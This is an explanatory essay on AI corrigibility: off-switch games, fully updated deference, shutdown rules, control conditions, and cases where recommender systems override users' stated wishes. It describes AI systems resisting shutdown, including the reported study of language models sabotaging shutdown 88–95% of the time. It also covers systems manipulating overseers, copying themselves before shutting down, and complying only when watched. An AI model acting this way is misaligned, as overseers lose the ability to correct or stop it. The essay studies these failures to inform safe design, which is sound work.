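Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. If she has version 1.0, running unknown code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. Refusing is worth 0, so the average over both versions is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

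The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. When asked, the user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does better. The improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which works but which she would have refused because she could not tell it apart from the code that crashes her computer.

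In this example, the assistant can easily fix the problem by telling her which type of code it has. She can then approve the two combinations that work and refuse the other two, for an average of 2, and the assistant can ask every time. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that always waiting is among the best plans if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, or if she already knows it all. If instead the assistant already knows everything she has observed, or she can tell it everything, it never needs to wait.

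Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant may wait for a person's decision less often when it can send her a few more messages, but still too few to describe everything it sees. The extra messages make new plans possible, and in the best of these the assistant may explain some situations to her and handle the others alone.

Giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer less, even as the results improve. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks her, and the average result is 1. When she knows the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. As long as both play as well as possible, the pair never does worse with more information or more communication.

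The assistant can wait less even when the person doesn't think about why it is asking. Giving such a person more information can also make the result worse, so the assistant could have an incentive to keep her less informed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues found a similar incentive to interfere with what a person can see.

In all these examples, acting without waiting gives the person a better average result by the measure both players share. Garber and colleagues reply that the measure may leave out some of what she cares about. In the file example, she might mind that the assistant ran code on her computer without permission, even when it worked. They also leave open how often such cases would arise in practice. The examples prove that deference can fall when information improves, so there is no general guarantee against it, but they do not show that it usually does.

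### Neth's criticism of the guarantee

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) argues that the original theorem relies on unrealistic assumptions about the robot as well as the person. Neth says the theorem requires the robot to maximize expected utility, be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and have perfect access to the person's preferences when she decides.

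The first two assumptions support the claim that free information is never harmful. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Designers might have good reasons to build such an agent, since many people are cautious in this way and may want their assistant to be too.

Updating by Bayes' rule is too hard to compute exactly in general, so real machines will approximate it. An advanced one would also know that its updating could go wrong. Neth points out that any such doubt, however small, creates some situation in which the agent does best by refusing free information. A guarantee meant to hold in every situation therefore fails. This is weaker evidence about any particular robot, because that situation may be nothing like the robot's actual task, such as booking a hotel.

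The third assumption causes more trouble. Suppose the robot thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average. If her answer always reflects her real preference, proposing the booking and waiting for her answer is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the robot waits. Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, because the robot mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Waiting is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the robot books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

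The robot has a 10% chance of being wrong, yet it will not accept a 2% chance that her answer is wrong, because the stakes are unequal. She loses 5 on average from a bad booking, but 45 if a good one is wrongly blocked. The more confident the robot is, the smaller the chance of error it will tolerate in her answer, so Neth can construct a similar example for any ε above zero.

A robot in this position may still be willing to listen. At ε = 2%, it would lose nothing by hearing her answer, as long as it was free to ignore it. But it would book the hotel even if she said no. Neth concludes that wanting to learn from a person is different from deferring to her, because deferring also means giving up the option to ignore her.

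*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the robot can learn from a person's decision about whether to switch it off only if a designer has built in an assumption about how rational that person is.

Neth also answers the objection that a robot should sometimes overrule a person whose answers are unreliable, as Milli and colleagues argued about ordinary orders. Neth agrees that this looks sensible if the robot starts with reasonable beliefs about the person. But the off-switch game was supposed to help designers who can't specify a person's goals correctly, by making the robot defer whatever it believes. If its deference depends on its starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think that is easier.

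Another objection is that failures to defer might be extremely rare. Neth replies that even one could be serious if the action is irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of a robot whose plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. He also sees little reason to expect such failures to be rare, because he thinks misleading answers are common. If designers made the robot ignore the possibility of misleading answers, it would misunderstand people in the many tasks where they do mislead.

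The part of this criticism about misleading answers extends a limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already identified. They proved their guarantee only for a rational person, and showed that it fails for a sufficiently noisy one. Neth adds that a faulty microphone can have the same effect as a faulty decision, and that a very small error can be enough to break the guarantee. His argument does not refute the more modest claim that uncertainty gives a robot some reason to defer. In the first hotel example, the robot still has that reason at error rates of up to 30%.

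A fixed bonus for obeying, considered in the previous section, stops protecting a person's decision once the stakes are high enough. For a firmer guarantee, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction *lexical priority* over everything else the robot values. The robot first rules out any option that evades the instruction, and only then compares how well the remaining options serve the task, so no benefit to the task can outweigh the instruction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts correction and shutdown.

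If shutdown instructions have lexical priority, the robot will accept them even when it is certain of the person's goals or doesn't trust her judgment. But it also can't refuse on the grounds that her judgment is poor. A self-driving car built this way would stop even if a toddler told it to, unless its designers had decided in advance whose instructions count.

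## Whether deference survives learning and design errors

An assistant that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. In the hotel example, a robot that is 70% sure of a booking tolerates an error rate of up to 30% in its owner's decisions, but one that is 99% sure tolerates only 1%. This does the owner little harm if the robot has learned correctly, but if it has learned the wrong thing, it becomes least willing to accept correction when she most needs to correct it.

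### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted a system that would accept correction even then. They set four requirements. A corrigible system must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tell the programmers
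4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems

An assistant violates the second requirement if it would obey any shutdown order but persuades its owner not to give one, and it violates the fourth if it shuts itself down after starting a copy elsewhere.

Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make a system defer to people. In their example, a system has to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and its programmers expect to stop any alarming behavior by telling it they are dissatisfied. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to keep it from drugging people. The programmers' mistake is in the rule the system uses to learn what is good, and the system's uncertainty doesn't extend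 to that rule.

They also tried giving an agent one goal for when its shutdown button is pressed and another for when it is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gets a utility of 10 from its normal task and *s* from shutting down, and that the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can make sure that they press it or that they don't, but doing either reduces its utility by 1. Its expected utility is 5 + 0.5*s* if it leaves the button alone, 9 if it prevents the press, and *s* − 1 if it causes the press. The agent therefore prevents the press if *s* is below 8 and causes it if *s* is above 12. If interfering reduces its utility by only 0.01, the range in which it leaves the button alone shrinks to between 9.98 and 10.02.

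If the payoff for having the button pressed is too large, an agent that cannot press it might do something harmful to get the programmers to press it. Making the payoff the same whether or not the button is pressed removes the incentives to cause or prevent a press in this simple case, but none of the paper's schemes met all the conditions it set.

### Nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of that paper, and his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raise a more general objection to Russell's approach, called the *problem of fully updated deference*. Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a robot that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer rushes to switch it off, so the robot rules out blue paperclips.

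Suppose that the remaining two goals are equally likely and that completely satisfying the right one is worth 1. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average, and so is satisfying each goal halfway. If the programmer switches the robot off and people can achieve 60% of what it could have, shutdown is worth 0.6, so the robot prefers it to either of those options. But the robot could also stay on and find out which goal is right before pursuing it. If finding out reduces the value by 0.05, this option is worth 0.95, so the robot resists shutdown.

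If people do want one of those two things, a robot that resists serves them better. The danger is that they want neither, as with Alexander's robot, which has learned people's favorite color and is wrong about everything else. The robot can also resist before it has finished learning. As Yudkowsky points out, it can predict that it will gather the evidence later and protect itself in the meantime.

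A less outlandish mistake can have the same effect. Suppose a robot assumes that a traveler wants either the closest hotel or the cheapest, but she uses a wheelchair and wants a hotel without steps. By chance, each of her past choices was 1.5 times as likely for someone who wants the closest hotel as for someone who wants the cheapest. After 20 choices, the robot puts the odds on "closest" at about 3,300 to 1.

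The robot proposes a nearby, expensive hotel with steps at the door, and she refuses. If the robot assumes that people answer wrongly 5% of the time, her refusal divides the odds that she wants this hotel by 19, which leaves them at 175 to 1, or a probability of 99.4%. After a third refusal, the robot would favor the cheapest hotel instead, but that hotel may also have steps.

### The disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky

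In a reply included in Alexander's essay, Russell treats "do nothing and keep observing" as one more action that the robot can propose in the off-switch game. He sees no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless. But if it could do harm, for example because the robot is blocking railway tracks, the robot can't be sure that people will allow it, so it has a reason to let them decide. Yudkowsky answers in the same essay that the robot will stop asking once it no longer expects useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and will then act on whatever mixture of beliefs it has left.

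Russell also objects that the paperclip story assumes a prior that rules out nearly everything people might want. He argues that a robot should start with a weak prior and converge gradually. Even if its prior excluded the exact truth, a goal that gave people 99.9% of what they could have would probably serve them far better than their own unaided efforts. But Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule anyone knows how to state would end up so far from human values that maximizing the result would destroy everything people care about. Alexander doesn't say who is right, but he identifies the crux as whether an AI could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and can't be corrected.

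They also disagree about how much it helps to specify a learning rule instead of a goal. Russell compares it to writing down a proven algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct rule would be much simpler than a complete description of human preferences. But he argues that a perfect rule would remove the need for correction without making the system accept it. If the programmers got one line wrong, the system would not let them fix it.

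Defenders of uncertainty can extend Russell's argument. If the robot's list of possible goals includes the true one, it resists shutdown only when it expects people to be better off with it running. If it is right, shutting it down would be a mistake. If it is wrong, it either has a bug, which could defeat almost any safety measure, or has drawn bad conclusions from the evidence. The latter is a real risk, since developers may select systems more for acting effectively than for having accurate beliefs. But defenders would attribute that failure to a bad prior or bad reasoning, not to deference.

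Skeptics can accept that diagnosis and still think the objection succeeds. Many of them became interested in corrigibility because they do not expect anyone to find a learning rule that would reach the right answer even with unlimited data, and behavior alone cannot supply one. They hoped corrigibility would protect people without such a rule. If uncertainty protects people only when the rule is right, people still need that rule.

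That leaves some room for optimism. An assistant may remain far from learning everything, and the science of human behavior may improve fast enough to keep the assistant's model adequate. The assistant may also learn that people want to be able to correct it long before it learns most of their other preferences. Some mistakes, such as killing people, are unlikely at any stage because an assistant needs very little evidence to learn that people do not want them.

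*The Veto Variable* points to a further reason for deference that could remain after an assistant has learned what people want. Even an assistant that knows this exactly may make mistakes in carrying it out, and it will still value human oversight if it expects oversight to catch them. It loses this reason too if it is equally sure of its own competence.

### A sign error

A single bug can make a robot ignore correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action is worth 1 to its owner. The risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it either gains 2 or loses 50. The owner knows θ and tells the robot which action to take.

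In 10% of cases, the reward function has a plus sign where it should have a minus. The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever she says. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, θ is 1 and she loses 50. This costs her 2.5 on average. Even if she gives the right order every time, the game as a whole is worth

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

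She would do better not to play. Now suppose she can order the robot to shut down partway through the risky action, which gives a result of 0. Nothing changes if the robot treats her order as evidence, because it still thinks finishing is worth at least 2.

Carey then gives the robot a fixed rule to obey shutdown orders. The human can now tell it to take the safe action, and shut it down if it starts the risky one. A working robot earns her 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. If she also uses what she knows about θ, she can average 1.45, because the rule removes the entire loss of 2.5.

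The fixed rule fails once the robot can take a route on which she has no chance to give the order, because the rule governs only what the robot does when it receives an order. The faulty robot predicts that it would have to obey orders that people sometimes give by mistake, so it takes that route. The loss is again 2.5, and the game is again not worth playing.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts itself down and the game is worth nothing. If the reward equals what the robot expects from carrying on, the robot stays within reach of the button as long as avoiding it would leave the robot worse off. But the robot may gain slightly by avoiding the button, for instance by using the button's hardware for something else, and in that case it avoids the button.

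Carey also found a case that the trial period of obedience misses. Suppose a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one, and carries out the bad one whenever it means to do either. During the trial, it seems to predict every order perfectly. Afterwards, it does the wrong thing forever, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down again.

All of this depends on the robot assigning zero probability to the error it actually has. Suppose the robot with the wrong sign allowed a 10% chance that the sign was wrong, and assumed that people give the wrong order 0.5% of the time. If its formula were right, nobody would order the safe action except by mistake. When the person does order it, the robot becomes about 92% sure that the sign is wrong, and obeys. This supports Russell's case for a broad prior. Carey answers that designers cannot anticipate everything that might matter,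 and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if the rest of the program were badly wrong. The robot should have no incentive to damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it.

### Orders that replace reasons

The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of human authority helps explain what such a module adds. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. An assistant that treats orders as evidence never subjects its will to anyone else's, because it weighs each order against everything else it knows.

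The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that, on Raz's account, a legitimate authority's order is both a reason to do what it requires and a reason not to act on certain other considerations. The order replaces those considerations, even if they are valid, instead of outweighing them. It may replace only some of the relevant considerations. For example, a manager's instruction can settle which task is more efficient without settling whether the task is dangerous or immoral.

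A fixed shutdown rule can work the same way. It excludes the robot's estimate of how much good continuing would do, which is the estimate that Carey's sign error corrupts. The faulty robot still calculates that finishing is worth 54, but that figure no longer affects whether it stops. OpenAI's rule that inferred preferences never override instructions similarly excludes one kind of reason for departing from a request but leaves others, such as harm to third parties.

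Raz thinks an authority is justified if people would act better, by the reasons that apply to them, when they follow its orders than when they rely on their own judgment. The off-switch robot similarly compares error rates, but it does so itself, using a model that may be wrong. A designer who makes shutdown orders binding has made this comparison in advance for all such orders.

According to Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz also requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. A robot with a faulty model of people may be unable to form such beliefs, which is a reason for its designer to decide who has legitimate authority over it. The designer can misjudge this too, as with the car that obeys a toddler.

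Some philosophers deny that it is reasonable to ignore a valid reason completely. This matters in practice for an assistant that runs an electricity network, because an immediate shutdown could be dangerous. If the assistant must ignore every reason to keep running, it must also ignore that danger. The designer therefore has to define shutdown so that it includes handing over control safely.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

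Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what else a binding shutdown order needs. They define three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the system, along with any others it has created, shuts down whenever the person asks.
- *Vigilance*: she asks whenever shutdown would be better for her, given what she knows.
- *Caution*: shutting the system down would not, on average, leave her worse off than a neutral baseline.

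A system that meets all three conditions provably does no harm on average. Obedience is useless if the system keeps the person overseeing it from noticing that something is wrong. Caution is needed because a system could make itself so indispensable that even an attentive person would not dare to switch it off.

Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates a user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. They call such a system *shutdown aligned* because it stops exactly when it should. But if the user came to want only that the chatbot do as she says, it would leave her worse off than if it had shut down. An assistant that has learned her preferences perfectly can likewise serve her well without being under her control. Carey and Everitt proved that she keeps control if and only if the assistant is obedient and she is vigilant. Control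 here means that she never does worse than with shutdown, however her values change, as long as the change does not make her less vigilant.

This control requires someone to supervise the system constantly, and a single lapse breaks the guarantee. A person who asks for shutdown every time is perfectly vigilant but gets no help from the system. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a system that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, if the overall result is still good for her.

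Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that pursues a task subject to the three conditions. But they acknowledge that vigilance and caution are defined by what is truly good for the person, and a system that knew this would hardly need her instructions. In practice, designers would have to approximate the conditions, perhaps by having other AI systems debate a plan in front of her or by favoring actions with small or reversible effects.

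### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds the priority of human control into the assistant's objectives. There are five, in order of importance:

1. propose each action and wait for approval
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid effects that close off other options
5. do the task

The assistant adds the five scores together, but the higher objectives carry so much more weight that success at the task cannot make up for failure on a higher one. For example, if we leave out the middle three objectives and a task is worth between −10 and 10, acting without approval can gain at most 20. The assistant scores 1 on the first objective for waiting and −1 for acting, a difference of 2, so any weight above 10 on that objective makes it wait.

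High enough stakes can outweigh a fixed bonus for obeying, so Nayebi's design limits the stakes. If the designer does this by counting every value above 10 as 10, the assistant cannot distinguish a task worth 10 from one worth 1,000. Some of Raz's critics think that an order which seems to exclude other reasons is just a very heavy reason. The bonus in this design works as they describe, and it acts like an exclusion because the limit keeps the task's value from outweighing it.

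The rule's larger drawback is that it makes the assistant ask about everything. In the calendar example from Horvitz's work, when the assistant is 99% sure its help is wanted, the expected utility is 9.7 for acting and 7.9 for asking, so the rule lowers expected utility by 1.8 each time. A person who has to approve hundreds of steps may also stop reading them, and approval protects her only if she pays attention. Carey and Everitt's paper proves that an assistant can be corrigible and still do harm. Its guarantee of benefit also assumes vigilance and caution, as the paper defines them.

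The paper also considers an assistant that has learned the five objectives imperfectly. For a single decision, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the error. The theorem for a series of decisions applies only narrowly, because it requires each safety margin to exceed the most the assistant could gain from all later steps combined. Since the same weights determine the margins and the gains, this is possible only if the assistant values a reward one step ahead at less than an eleventh of the same reward now. Even at a twelfth, the upper limit on the chance of a violation grows about twelvefold with each extra step and is soon too high to rule anything out. The design might still work on long tasks, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it.

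### Proposals from 2026

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers making shutdown the AI's main goal and its assigned task a secondary one. This deliberately creates the incentive to seek shutdown that Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid. The AI runs inside a weak barrier, with an off switch just outside it and a much stronger barrier around both. An AI with modest abilities can't reach the switch, so it does its task, while one capable enough to be dangerous breaks through the weak barrier and turns itself off. If the danger is unrestricted internet access, for instance, the designers can set up a website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits.

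Under this design, people lose the most capable assistants, including any that would have been safe. They might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier, until the design no longer stops an AI in time. They might also come to depend on an AI that one day gets past the barrier and switches itself off. Conitzer adds that the AI might choose a destructive way to shut down, or first make large changes to the world to ensure that the shutdown succeeds.

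Another approach is to train an agent not to care how long it runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a version by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grids. Their agents try to do as well as possible for any given length of run, but choose at random between short and long runs. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 101, an ordinary agent extends its run and collects 101, while an indifferent one averages 51. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit. However, the loss arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs, so there is none if its owner decides the length.

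Thorstad doubts that the tax is justified. Theorems about shutdown resistance often describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to honor it. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent that sometimes fails to do what people want, he argues, is still a long way from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is a fair criticism of the theorems, but it relies on the agent taking the request as a warning, and Carey's faulty robot carries on after receiving the same request.

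Experiments show that telling a language model to obey does not bind it as a built-in rule would. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models math problems and announced partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Even when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that much of it came from unclear instructions.

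An outside system can also enforce the order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a software layer that controls what an agent may do and lets people narrow or withdraw its permissions. This is similar to Carey's separate shutdown module, since people can withdraw a permission without the agent's agreement. The agent becomes less useful whenever a task needs a permission it lacks. The paper warns that research on authorization usually assumes an agent will follow such controls, while safety researchers worry about agents that reason about the controls and comply only when someone is watching. The layer also can't detect an agent that stays within its permissions but games the measure of success.

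## Cases in which inferred preferences overrode stated wishes

The robots that overrule people in the earlier sections exist mostly in proofs and simulations. But many people already use video feeds that infer their tastes, and some have used thermostats that learn their habits or robot arms that predict what they are reaching for. These inferences sometimes conflict with what the person asked for. Judging whether the inference or the request was right requires evidence other than the behavior the system learned from, such as a goal the person stated in advance.

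### Robot arms that guess the goal

Someone with limited use of her hands can steer a robot arm with a joystick, but it is slow because the joystick controls only two of the arm's six kinds of movement at a time, so she has to keep switching modes. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*) built an arm that uses her joystick movements as evidence of what she wants to reach and adds its own movements.

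The arm starts moving before the person's goal is clear. Like the gem-fetching robot, it chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals, and it counts only the person's input as evidence, not its own movements. If three pieces of food lie close together on a plate and nothing yet indicates which one she wants, the arm moves toward the plate at once, because that brings the fork closer to all three. It turns left or right only after her joystick input provides some evidence of which piece she wants.

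The arm carries out her joystick command and adds its own movement to it, so she can overpower the help by pushing the other way, but she has to keep pushing.

The researchers compared this arm with a standard method called *blending*, which helps only once its confidence in a single goal is high. In the first study, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup with each system. They were faster with early help (p = 0.006) and used the joystick less (p = 0.021). In two trials plotted in the paper, grasping an object took roughly 14 seconds with blending and 7 or 8 with early help.

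People noticed that they were faster, but they did not like the system better and felt less in control of it (p = 0.007). On a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for early help, their average preference was 2.9, although with ten people this did not differ significantly from neutral. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), the first report of the study, quotes a participant who got faster with practice but still disliked feeling that the arm had a mind of its own.

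The recordings help explain the dislike. People who preferred early help let the arm do most of the task and nudged it toward the right object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against it. For one person in the second group, the researchers calculated what the arm would have done if it had known the goal for certain, and that person would still have been pushing against it. The arm was approaching the right object in a way this person didn't want, and its model of people didn't account for that preference.

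The second study used a harder task. Twenty-three people without disabilities tried to spear one of three bites of food with a fork held by the arm, and the researchers analyzed the results of 22. Each person drove the arm alone, with blending, and with early help. In a fourth condition, the arm chose and fetched a bite by itself. In the other three, participants first said aloud which bite they wanted. The arm did not use these statements, so the researchers could use them to check its inferences independently.

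With early help, people got the bite they had named more often than with blending (p = 0.0498) or when driving the arm alone (p = 0.021). They were also faster and used the joystick less than with either (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and eight of them never had to switch modes. Blending gave no help 69% of the time, because it could not identify the bite with confidence until the fork had almost reached it. By then, people had done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downward.

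This time participants ranked early help above blending (p = 0.006), even though they again felt less in control. They did not rank early help significantly above driving the arm themselves. The fully automatic arm was the fastest, but on average participants ranked it below driving by hand, a difference that was also not significant. One participant complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

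The arm's camera sometimes slightly misjudged where a bite lay. People could see this and tried to shift the fork, but the arm kept pulling it back to the wrong spot. It could treat a push as evidence that the person wanted a different bite, but not as evidence that its map was off, much as the coffee robot could not recognize an order for one cup as correct. Javdani and colleagues think some people managed to correct the aim despite the resistance, which would explain why early help succeeded slightly, though not significantly, more often than the automatic arm. They suggest that the arm should help less when it detects such a struggle.

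### "Not interested" on YouTube and TikTok

A video feed learns mainly from what people watch. Its buttons for rejecting a video are the closest thing it offers to a way of stating a wish. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for a healthier internet, tested how much effect YouTube's buttons have. Its report, *Does This Button Work?*, used data from 22,722 volunteers and a survey of 2,757 people.

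In Mozilla's study *Meager and inadequate*, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every YouTube video. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the fifth, it sent nothing. Research assistants then reviewed about 40,000 pairs, each made up of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and judged whether the two were too similar. In one pair, a participant had rejected a video about the scariest twist endings in horror films and was later recommended one about the scariest opening scenes.

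Compared with sending nothing, the buttons prevented the following shares of these unwanted recommendations:

| Button | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The first two figures come from Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*, and the others come from Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that calculating the rates in other ways made no meaningful difference.

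Mozilla points out that the two stronger buttons resemble instructions, while "Dislike" and "Not interested" resemble expressions of taste. Even "Don't recommend channel", the clearest instruction, did not always work. In the group that sent it, 0.1% of later recommendations still came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.4% in the group that sent nothing. Some people who sent it may have gone back to watch the channel, which would have given YouTube a reason to show it again, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

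YouTube objected that the researchers had misunderstood the buttons, which a spokesperson said block a particular video or channel, not a whole topic (Fudzilla, 2022). If so, YouTube followed many of the requests to the letter. But it treats watching a horror video as evidence that the viewer would like similar ones, while it treats rejecting one mostly as an instruction about that video. A system that generalizes from what people watch but not from what they reject will tend to overestimate how much they want to see.

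A second study, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), found that "Not interested" works much better. It used automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the political left or the alt-right, and then repeatedly used a single method to try to get rid of it. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of such recommendations from the homepage on average, more than any other method. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a video while it plays.

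The two studies collected data in the same year, so a change at YouTube is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The automated accounts rejected every video they could on a single topic and watched nothing more about it. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and otherwise watched as usual, possibly including similar videos. The button may therefore work well only when people also stop watching similar videos. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside videos, where the buttons had less effect in both studies.

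Many people never use the "Not interested" button. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, and 44% did not know the button existed. When Mozilla made rejection a single click, participants with 50 or fewer rejections sent 50 per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 among similar participants without the new button. A system that hides its controls collects little evidence of what people don't want, and may then treat the lack of rejections as satisfaction.

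In the newest audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens on TikTok when a person's behavior contradicts an earlier rejection. TikTok's feed relies heavily on signals such as how long someone watches. The researchers found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that accounts with identical histories could then behave differently.

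In the first test, the copied accounts had all watched cooking videos. Two kept watching them, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not Interested". Of the next 400 videos shown to each pair, 122 were about cooking for the pair that kept watching, 64 for the pair that skipped, and 19 for the pair that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure is 84% lower than the first and statistically indistinguishable from what an account with no history would see.

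Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, the button reduced the topic in the feed significantly more than skipping did. The accounts that used the button had watched each video on the topic before rejecting it, so the feed received both signals, and the rejection outweighed the watching.

In the last phase, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and watched it again whenever it came up. For each topic, the table shows the number of experiments, out of five, in which these accounts then got significantly more of it than accounts that kept rejecting it.

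| Topic | After skipping | After "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

An assistant that infers preferences will override a stated wish when it sees enough contrary behavior, unless a rule protects the wish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one click on "Not Interested" divides the odds that a person likes a topic by 20, and that each video on the topic she watches to the end multiplies them by 1.2. Each view is weak evidence, but she watches many more videos than she rejects, and after 17 of them the views outweigh the click.

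The experiment cannot show whether TikTok was right to bring a topic back, because automated accounts have no wishes. A person who rejected cooking videos and then starts watching them again has probably changed her mind. Someone who rejected betting videos because he was trying to stop gambling, and then starts watching them again, may be relapsing and would want the feed to keep following his earlier request. The viewing records of these two people could look the same.

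### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

In the YouTube and TikTok cases, people told the system what they didn't want. Usually a feed has no such statement and ranks posts by how likely a person is to click, reply or linger. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well this ranking serves people on Twitter, now called X. They recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

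People liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only slightly better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (P = 0.022), and they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations (P = 0.005). The political tweets it chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the algorithm's choices expressed more hostility toward people's political opponents and made readers feel worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, which suggested that they preferred it, even though they said they liked its choices of political tweets less.

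Twitter inferred from engagement what these users wanted, but for political tweets their own answers contradicted the inference. Twitter had never seen those answers, so it would be too strong to say that it overruled these users.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's tweets, about 20 in all, by what that person had said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without showing people more from their own side.

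The survey answers are also imperfect evidence of what is good for people. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one instead of reading them in a feed as they normally would. Their reported feelings are also inconclusive, because the algorithm's choices made them both angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations) and happier (by 0.12). Milli and colleagues measured these effects at a single point in time, so their results do not show which feed would leave people better off after a year.

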